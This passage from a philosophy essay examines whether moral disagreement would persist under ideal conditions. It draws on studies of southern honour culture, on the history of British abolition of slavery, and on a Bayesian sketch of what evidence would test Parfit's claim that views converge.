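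A second experiment tested something closer to moral judgement. Nisbett and Cohen sent employers around the country letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to a serious crime. In some letters, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to come outside. In others, he had stolen cars because he needed money. Southern employers responded more helpfully to the killer than northern ones did, but there was no such difference for the thief. One southern employer wrote that anyone could probably have found themselves in the killer's situation.

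Doris and Plakias argue that the usual explanations of disagreement don't fit. Northerners and southerners both know that the name is an insult and that the man in the bar is dead. An employer a thousand miles away gains nothing by excusing the killing. There is also no reason to think southerners are generally less rational. So the disagreement might survive ideal conditions, which would make it what Tersman calls a "radical" disagreement. If so, it is an important exception to the similarity between cultures that Knobe found in his review of experiments. Doris and his colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion is tentative.

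The experiments are better evidence about anger and sympathy than about moral belief. A student's cortisol can rise while he thinks hitting the man would be wrong. The employer who wrote that anyone could have been in that situation was offering an excuse, and people can excuse an act without thinking it right. Northerners and southerners may disagree about how much provocation reduces blame, but that is a smaller moral difference than a dispute about whether killing is permissible.

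An unnoticed disagreement about facts is also possible. Someone brought up in a culture of honour may believe that a man who ignores one insult will soon face worse. In some towns that may be true, and both groups could then be applying the same principle about self-protection to different circumstances.

Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, replies to Doris and his colleagues by considering how people acquire moral norms. If southerners and northerners simply absorbed their norms from the people around them, they may never have tested those norms against their other beliefs. Nisbett and Cohen's explanation strengthens this objection. On their account, the southern norm once protected cattle and persisted after the herds were gone. An office worker who learned where his reaction came from might start to doubt it, as Lenman's hypnotised man would, or he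 might decide that standing up for oneself is worthwhile for its own sake.

In *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, Dan Demetriou goes further and rejects the deterrence explanation. He thinks norms of honour regulate competition for prestige, which makes them very different from liberal norms. This difference deepens the disagreement, and so helps Doris and Plakias. But Demetriou also finds principles of honour plausible in some contexts, and concludes that there may be several genuine kinds of moral value. If so, northerners and southerners might each be partly right. They could agree that honour and restraint both matter, but they would still have to decide which matters more when someone challenges them to a fight.

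### How Britain turned against slavery

Parfit thought that history supports his view, since people now agree about many questions that used to divide them. Michael Smith made a similar argument in *The Moral Problem*. The standard example of such agreement is slavery. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied how opinion about it changed in Britain, and she doubts that individual reflection alone could have produced the change.

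The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises a lecture by Anderson that begins with John Newton, the author of the hymn "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious and captained slave ships in the early 1750s without scruples. He left the sea in 1754 and later became a clergyman. He did not publish an account of his horror at what he had done until 1788, when a campaign against the slave trade had begun.

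Newton changed his mind when other people were publicly condemning the slave trade, and new facts can't explain the change. He had bought people on the African coast and carried them across the Atlantic in chains, so he already knew more about the trade than almost any of his readers, and he had had more than thirty years to reflect. Anderson argues that power biases moral judgement because those who benefit from an institution can ignore the people it harms. On her account, those who benefit have to be forced to listen, for example by petitions, boycotts or revolts.

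Information did matter to people who knew less than Newton. Defenders of the slave trade called it a nursery for British seamen, but the campaigner Thomas Clarkson used ships' records to show that it killed sailors in large numbers. Abolitionists also circulated a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed hundreds of people packed side by side below deck. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons about the trade spread across the country within a few years, and how people of different classes and religions refused to buy slave-grown sugar. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions, with about 390,000 signatures. This looks much like what Parfit would predict, since many people with no plantation to protect condemned the trade when they learned what it was like.

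Parliament moved more slowly. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution delayed the campaign, and the slave trade remained legal until 1807. Parliament did not pass an act to abolish slavery in the Caribbean colonies until 1833. By then enslaved people had rebelled repeatedly, most recently in Jamaica in 1831–32, where tens of thousands took part. The planters' allies had also lost many of their seats through the Reform Act of 1832. Even then Parliament paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and made most of the people it was supposedly freeing work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for several more years. Because Parliament had bought the planters' consent, we can infer little from the vote about whether argument had persuaded them.

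Changed interests also made condemnation easier. Many people in Britain's growing industrial towns did not depend on the Caribbean for their livelihoods, and they were gaining political influence. But interests don't explain everything, since more than 10,000 people in Manchester signed a petition against the slave trade in 1788, although the town's mills used slave-grown cotton and its merchants sold cloth to slave traders.

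Anderson also thinks that abolition gave people evidence they could not have obtained by reflection. Defenders of slavery had predicted that freed people would turn to violence or refuse to work. After emancipation there was no general massacre, and freed people worked, though many preferred to farm their own plots. Some British observers called emancipation a failure because sugar production in Jamaica fell sharply. They had the facts, but whether emancipation had failed depended on how much sugar mattered compared with people's freedom to leave a plantation.

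The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that moral beliefs usually follow ways of life, so that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. A sceptic could similarly say that we lose nothing by condemning slavery because we no longer rely on it. This partly undermines our present agreement as evidence, but it does less to undermine the beliefs of the people who gave up sugar or signed petitions against their own town's trade, because those beliefs went against their interests. The belief that slavery was permissible was very convenient for the people who profited from it.

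The agreement may have a single source, which is a more serious problem for Parfit. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign against slavery to a particular group of people and to the circumstances that the American Revolution created. No earlier opposition to slavery had become a lasting and successful movement, according to a summary of an interview with Brown by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. Instead, the British one influenced much of the world, helped by the Royal Navy's suppression of other countries' slave trading. If nations agree for this reason, their agreement is weaker evidence, like that of Huemer's witnesses after they have conferred.

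Brown's point is about antislavery movements, but people objected to slavery long before any such movement existed. Critics questioned it in many civilisations, and enslaved people everywhere resisted it. Their objections are more independent than the laws that governments later copied from one another. Enslaved people had a personal stake in the question, so a rule that ignored everyone with a stake would have excluded the people who understood slavery best. Rawls's judges avoid this mistake only if they take seriously his requirement to hear from everyone concerned.

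So slavery became an easy question in Britain partly because people learned and thought about it, but political conflict determined when they had to do so and when the law changed. Conflict seems to have played an even larger role in Haiti, which ended slavery through revolution, and in the United States, which ended it through civil war.

Slavery was also probably never a hard case in the sense that matters here. People disputed it bitterly, but anyone who fairly weighed the planters' profits against the lives of the people they enslaved would not have found the balance close. Its history is therefore a good reason to expect agreement where ignorance and self-interest cause the dispute, but a much weaker reason to expect agreement about how to weigh a lamb's happy life against its early death. And if Anderson is right that people with power listen when those they harm force them to, lambs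 are at a particular disadvantage because they can't petition or revolt.

### What would be stronger evidence

Philosophers, Hopi farmers, southern employers and Caribbean planters all fall far short of ideal conditions, so a defender of the Convergence Claim can expect them to disagree, and their disagreement is only weak evidence against the claim. Suppose someone initially gives the claim a 50% chance of being true. They think there is an 80% chance that today's philosophers would be divided about meat if the claim is true, and a 95% chance if it is false. Learning that philosophers are divided should lower their confidence in the claim to about 46%. These figures are invented, but the drop will be small whenever disagreement is almost as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

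Actual agreement is weak evidence for the same reason, since people can agree because they share a bias or an upbringing. Tersman adds that philosophers have not agreed on which shortcomings ideal conditions would remove. They still dispute, for example, whether emotion is one of them. He thinks it may be premature to estimate confidently how much disagreement is radical until they settle such questions.

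Researchers could do better if supporters and opponents of Parfit agreed, before seeing anyone's answers, on a list of what counts as knowing the facts about sheep farming, understanding the main arguments and having no stake in the answer. They could then recruit people from several cultures who disagree about the lamb, and measure their factual beliefs as well as their verdicts. They would randomly assign some participants to spend years learning and debating, with the arguments presented in different orders, and the others to carry on as usual.

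If Parfit is right, people who began on opposite sides should move towards each other as they come closer to meeting the agreed conditions, whatever order they met the arguments in. A result much harder to explain away would be that they understood one another perfectly, agreed about every fact they could think of and were still as far apart as before. Someone who was 50% confident in the Convergence Claim, and thought this result had a 20% chance if the claim were true and an 80% chance if it were false, should lower their confidence to 20%. A defender could still say that the participants needed more time, but would have to explain why the years already spent had made no difference.
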